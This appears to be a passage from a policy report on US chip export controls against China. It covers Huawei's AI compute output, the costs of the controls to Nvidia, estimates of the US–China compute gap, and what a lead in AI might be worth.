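IFP forecast that China would make 1 to 4 percent as much AI compute as the United States in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of just under 4 percent is higher than IFP's 2026 forecast, but it compares Huawei with Nvidia, while IFP compared Chinese production with American production. IFP also based its forecast on how many dies and how much HBM China could make, whereas about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips contain foreign HBM.

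Satellite images show more directly what Huawei has installed. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which projects 141,000 by early 2028. Epoch AI used moving cooling fans as part of its evidence for when each building opened. Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. You can't infer China's total compute from one site, but Horinger is far smaller than the cluster of a million Ascends that Allen thought Huawei and DeepSeek could credibly build.

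### Miller's three tests

In July 2025, Chris Miller assessed the controls in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* by looking at China's chipmaking, its AI models and its share of the world market for AI infrastructure.

Miller thinks the controls succeeded on chipmaking. Without them, SMIC would have received an extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. He believes SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Instead, Huawei's biggest supplier in mid-2025 was the shell company that had bought its chips in Taiwan.

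He also sees success in the infrastructure market. The only foreign sale he found was a planned one of 3,000 Ascend chips for installation in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government announced and then retracted.

Miller thinks the controls have done little to hold back Chinese models, which scored about as well as American ones on standard tests. A chip shortage may have made it harder to serve those models to users, since DeepSeek had to restrict access after releasing R1. But he cites reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips were unused. He suggests the controls may have contributed by leading state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons, though he calls the evidence weak.

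Miller judges Chinese chipmaking against what it would have been without controls, but Chinese models against American ones. Chinese models could equal American models and still be worse than they would have been with more compute. Allen argues in his CSIS report that without the controls China might already be ahead. The success of Chinese models is also weak evidence of Huawei's progress because, as IFP points out, Chinese companies have trained them overwhelmingly on American chips.

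### Did the controls make Huawei stronger?

Nvidia argues that the controls have backfired, and so do analysts at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, and some authors at the Brookings Institution. They reason that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Those sales pay for better chips, and the new customers help Huawei fix its software. Eventually Huawei makes enough good chips to sell abroad, where it competes with American companies.

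Huawei has gained customers. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market as Nvidia slips* that Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, are set to dominate the country's AI server market.

But Beijing protects Huawei's market too. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D. IFP expects Beijing to use purchasing rules to keep up demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does, though McGuire thought the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If IFP is right, lifting the controls would win back fewer customers for Nvidia than the critics suppose.

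It is also unclear how much the extra sales help Huawei in the short run. Huawei has more demand than it can meet, and more orders don't give it more HBM. IFP concludes that American chips sold to China would add to the country's compute without displacing Huawei's chips. Displacement becomes more likely as Huawei's output grows and it has to compete for buyers.

The money could matter more over a longer period. Huawei is investing $1.66 billion in a Shanghai research centre for chipmaking equipment. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Software may improve sooner, since it needs no restricted machines. Epoch AI describes a possible "flywheel" in which the controls push Chinese AI companies to use Ascend chips, the companies find problems,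 and Huawei fixes them, making the chips more attractive, though it thinks this process has barely begun.

Huawei is also trying to get around its lack of advanced lithography by stacking layers of circuits. The controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. However, Huawei doesn't plan to stack the circuits of an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack better ones.

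Analysts disagree mainly about whether the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking. In his Senate testimony, Allen points out that China progressed very quickly in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no export controls. China now dominates the production of both solar cells and the machines that make them. Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, from suppliers that also serve its Chinese competitors. In these industries, foreign companies helped build up their own rivals by doing business in China. Allen also cites a 2024 analysis by Bernstein, an investment research firm, of China's progress towards self-sufficiency in different parts of the chip industry. He reads it as showing that the difficulty of the technology and the nature of the market predicted progress better than export controls did.

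This evidence shows that China can advance quickly without export controls, but not that controls have no effect on its speed. Allen himself says that solar cells are much easier to make than advanced chips. Washington also chose to restrict the technologies that China found hardest, so progress in them would probably have been slow even if the controls sped it up somewhat. Allen offers the comparison as a warning against simple conclusions and says the controls have "both helped and hindered Chinese firms".

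His example of YMTC, which began replacing American tools before any significant controls applied to it, supports both sides. It suggests that relaxing the rules now wouldn't persuade Chinese companies to trust American suppliers again. But YMTC began the effort because of American action against ZTE, and it went well beyond wishing for self-reliance, which Allen distinguishes from progress.

Huawei's own history is better evidence than the example of solar cells. Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in 2019, using TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and Nvidia didn't sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. Using the process first doesn't prove that Huawei had the better chip, but it was much closer to Nvidia then than it is now. Losing access to TSMC set Huawei back by years. It also helped SMIC, whose yields were so poor that Huawei would have had little reason to use it if TSMC had still been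 available. The controls may therefore have weakened Huawei while speeding up the growth of its Chinese suppliers.

There is little sign so far of the foreign competition that the critics fear. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran a data centre with a large cluster of AI chips anywhere outside China. Huawei can't yet meet demand at home. That could change by 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. This would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026. Whether Huawei would have many chips left to export depends on how fast Chinese demand grows.

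## What do the controls cost, and what does the United States get for it?

Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence of what the chip controls cost American companies. The losses run to billions of dollars, but Nvidia has grown so fast that they are hard to see in its overall results.

### What Nvidia lost

When Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had already made or ordered chips that few customers outside China wanted. It took a $4.5 billion charge for them, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, still gives Nvidia's first figure of $5.5 billion.

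The charge covers only chips and orders Nvidia already had, so it leaves out later sales. Under the earlier controls, revenue from customers headquartered in China doubled from $12.3 billion to $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025. It fell to $19.7 billion the next year, as edgar.tools' *Segment Information* shows, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue dropped from 19 to 9 percent. These totals include products other than AI chips. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia sold $4.55 billion worth of goods to Chinese customers, less than half as much as a year earlier. It shipped no data centre chips of the H20's generation to China that quarter, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier.

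Nvidia thinks it could have sold far more in China. On its August 2025 earnings call, it called China a $50 billion opportunity for that year alone, according to dafinchi.ai's summary. Its executive pay plan suggests a smaller loss, because the plan's top revenue target automatically fell by $30 billion after the H20 rule, from $190 billion to $160 billion, The Energy Mag reports. Nvidia's revenue that year was $215.9 billion, well above the original target.

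### Would the money have paid for research?

ITIF argues that the American market is too small to support leading chip companies, which need worldwide sales to pay for their next products. If so, controls that protect America's lead today could gradually erode it.

Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research in the year to January 2026, or 8.6 percent of its revenue, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Applying that share to the lost sales gives a rough estimate of the research money that might be at stake, assuming the chips China didn't buy went unsold. If Nvidia lost only the $5.4 billion by which its Chinese revenue fell, its research budget would have lost about $460 million, or 2.5 percent. If it lost the whole $50 billion, the budget would have lost $4.3 billion, or 23 percent. The larger figure is an upper limit, because Nvidia did sell some chips in China that year.

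If Nvidia sold all of these chips to other customers at the same price, research would lose no money. If it sold 80 percent of them that way, the upper limit on the loss would fall from $4.3 billion to $860 million.

Finished H20s were hard to resell. Nvidia (2025) sold about $650 million worth outside China, which let it reverse only $180 million of the charge. But the factory capacity is easier to reuse, because Nvidia's best chips need the same production lines and memory. Nvidia assumed no sales of data centre computing products to China in the quarter to October 2026, and still reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier.

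Other customers may not have taken every chip China would have bought. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A company that can increase its orders that much could probably also have served some Chinese customers, given a year or two to plan.

Even so, more revenue probably wouldn't have led to much more research. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's revenue grew by $85 billion and its research spending grew by $5.6 billion, or 6.5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than it spent on research in the whole year to January. ITIF's argument is more plausible for companies with less cash.

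Losing a market can also do harm that doesn't show up in a research budget. Nvidia says its exclusion from China helped competitors attract developers and customers of their own. Supporters of this view can point to satellites, where the American share of the world market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005 after Washington tightened export controls, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). It has since recovered only to about half. But satellite buyers could turn to foreign companies with comparable products, whereas Huawei can't yet make enough chips to meet demand even in China.

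### Washington's share of the losses, and Beijing's

Washington's ban on the H20 lasted about four months. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of the chip in about the first ten weeks of the quarter, before the ban began (Nvidia, 2025). At that rate it would have sold another $7 billion to $8 billion before the first licences in August, though Chinese companies may have been buying more than usual because they expected a ban.

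After that, Beijing did more than Washington to stop H20 sales. Several Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from them. After members of Congress proposed mandatory security features for chips, China's government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, and Chinese regulators later banned purchases of it. Washington began licensing small amounts of the H200 in February 2026, but Nvidia reported for the quarter to April that it had earned nothing from them and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. Its November forecast still assumed no sales of data centre computing products to China.

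American controls are therefore responsible for some, but not all, of the sales Nvidia has lost since August 2025. US officials wanted at least 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20s, and H200s are subject to a 25 percent tariff. Without the controls, Nvidia would also be offering China its best chips, which Beijing might find harder to refuse. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, suggests that Beijing may have turned down the H20 to get the much stronger B30A. It predicted that Beijing's restrictions would be brief or limited unless Beijing was willing to fall further behind in compute. More than a year later, Beijing seems more willing to do that than the paper predicted.

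### Toolmakers, allies and retaliation

Allen makes a similar argument about chipmaking equipment. He notes that ASML bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for chips, which suggests the controls have shifted demand for machines to other countries rather than destroying it. If China can't make a chip, a manufacturer elsewhere has to, and it needs machines too. Some demand probably disappears, since a Chinese plant that throws away most of its dies needs more machines for each working chip than TSMC does.

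China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. When Chinese companies stockpiled machines in 2024, several American and allied toolmakers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue there, IFP reports. These sales kept the cost of the controls down, but they also helped China expand its chip industry. IFP now wants to ban all sales to China of the immersion lithography machines that can make advanced chips, which would cost ASML more than the current rules do. ITIF also prefers controls on machines to controls on chips, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish", though it accepts that toolmakers would need new markets.

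Under the November 2026 rule, a local data centre company in Brazil or the four Southeast Asian countries it singled out now needs a licence for advanced chips even if it has no Chinese customers, while its American competitors are largely exempt. This could push business towards American cloud companies. ITIF had warned that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to 120 countries, would drive buyers towards Chinese suppliers. That danger is smaller while Huawei has few chips to export, but Washington also needs these countries' cooperation. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can't match China's scale without pooling demand and production with its allies.

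China can retaliate in industries outside AI. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Lawfare, and manufacturers need these metals for products from electric motors to missiles. Chinese regulators have also pressured Nvidia directly. According to Game Industry Library (2026), they preliminarily found that Nvidia broke the terms of their approval for an earlier acquisition by selling degraded chips in China, which it did to comply with American rules.

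It's hard to say how much of China's retaliation to count as a cost of the chip controls, because Beijing is also responding to tariffs, investment barriers and blacklists. Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018 and 264 in 2024, many of them for evading controls on Russia, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds expect the threat of retaliation to help keep Washington from fully committing to strict enforcement of the chip controls.

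### Why compute matters even if Chinese models keep up

Chinese companies have released models that score almost as well as American ones, but Lennart Heim and Ashley Lin argue in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that this doesn't mean the controls have achieved little. A test score measures only how good one model is. Total compute also limits how much research companies can do and how many users they can serve, and it now affects how well models answer, because they do better when they can reason longer about each question. Lin and Heim add that the cost of the final training run leaves out much of the compute behind a model, because developers try many ideas and discard most of them, much as chemists do with mixtures.

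The obvious counterexample was DeepSeek, which reported training a model as good as GPT-4 for $5.6 million and offered its R1 reasoning model at 4 percent of the price of OpenAI's o1. Lin and Heim reply that the cost of a given AI result falls by about three quarters each year anyway, because better methods halve the compute it needs about every eight months and hardware performance for the same money doubles every two years. American companies can also use DeepSeek's discoveries, and with more chips they can build better models.

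Some critics say the chip shortage made DeepSeek more efficient. Lin and Heim reply that if scarcity led to better innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a company with 10,000 chips could have more reason to economise than one with 200,000, even if a company with almost none can't do much.

They also argued that controls take time to work, since DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the rules and trained V3 on H800s. This was a good argument in February 2025, but it weakens the longer Chinese models keep up. In July 2025, CNAS (2025) said the capability gap should widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. According to *Compute Access Emerges As The Decisive Bottleneck In US-China Frontier AI Competition* (2026), the AI company Anthropic still considered the gap narrow in May 2026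 and blamed loopholes in the controls and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If loopholes are the main reason, strict enforcement should visibly widen the gap within a year or two.

### How much of a lead do the controls buy?

IFP estimated in October 2025 that if China got no American chips, American companies would buy about 31 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2026. It assumed that American chip companies would make 26.1 million H100-equivalents, that three quarters of those not sold to China would go to American customers, and that Chinese companies would make about 630,000 (0.75 × 26.1 million ÷ 630,000 ≈ 31). The estimate covers only new chips and leaves out those already installed or rented abroad.

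| American chips that China gets in 2026 | US purchases ÷ Chinese purchases, if supply can grow | If supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of output, by smuggling | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30As equal to 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Large purchases from all American chip companies | 1.6 | 0.9 |

China makes so few chips that smuggling 4 percent of American output would reduce the gap by nearly two thirds. Epoch AI's later estimates for both Huawei and Nvidia are about a third higher than IFP's figures imply, so the ratios may not have changed much.

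The B30A would shrink the gap because buyers can largely make up for a weaker chip by buying more chips. It would have half the power of Nvidia's B300 at about half the price. IFP calculates that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, mainly because of the extra networking.

The supply assumption affects the cost of the controls as well as the benefit. If supply is fixed, a ban costs Nvidia little because other customers buy the chips, and American companies get more compute. If supply can grow, Nvidia loses the sales and American customers get no extra chips. It would be inconsistent to claim that Nvidia's chips all find other buyers while measuring the benefit with figures that assume growing supply, or to claim large lost sales while using figures that assume fixed supply.

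The bottom three rows also assume that Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips. It hasn't let them buy the H200, which has the same effect as part of the American policy, so the second row is probably the closest to what happened in 2026.

Rhodium Group compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. This measure is broader than IFP's, so its ratios are lower. In one scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies, and the United States has 6 times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027. In the other, Washington strictly enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, and the ratio is 12.

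| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Extra lead from strict enforcement | 6 months | 14 months | 6 months |

The last row is a rough conversion based on Lin and Heim's estimate of how fast methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a company with half as much compute as its rival can match the rival's present results eight months later. Each doubling of the compute gap therefore adds about eight months to the lead. This assumes that both sides know the same methods and that the weaker side gets no new chips in the meantime. Real leads would probably be shorter. By the same rule, a sixfold gap should already put China about 21 months behind, far more than the narrow gap Anthropic describes.

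Anthropic hopes for a longer lead, 12 to 24 months by 2028, if Washington tightens the controls and blocks workarounds. The company competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would benefit from tighter controls. Rhodium thinks a messy outcome between its two scenarios is most likely.

### What is a lead worth?

Six months could be worth a great deal or fairly little, depending on how AI develops. Goujon and Reynolds think the central question is what happens if AI systems become able to build their successors without human help, which they call full recursive self-improvement. They don't think this is possible yet but say it may be close.

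If such systems improve very quickly, the first country to get them could pull far ahead before its rival catches up. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a short time to use its compute lead to do this. They also see a lead as a safety margin. If self-improving AI is dangerous, American companies may want to develop it more slowly, but they would risk losing their lead unless China slowed down too.

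Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, sees self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. On that view, a six-month lead means six months of somewhat better models. Most of the benefits would come later, as factories, laboratories and armed forces learn to use AI. China has advantages there that chip controls don't affect. Lawfare points to China's lead in batteries, power generation and industrial robots, and to its expected 45 percent share of global manufacturing by 2030.

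If AI progress were slow, compute would still matter, but the important years would come later, when China's own chip production matters more. In Rhodium's strict scenario, that production determines whether the gap in 2030 is 5 or 17. American rules on chipmaking machines could affect that outcome more than rules on chips.

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. His CSIS report calls for targeted restrictions and sustained investment in American innovation. Many supporters of the controls would agree, and Lin and Heim also say a compute lead has to be part of a broader strategy. People who agree on this could still disagree about whether controls are worthwhile without the investment. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself in 2027 would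 want the delay anyway, but if the contest lasts decades, the value of the delay depends mostly on what the United States builds in the meantime.
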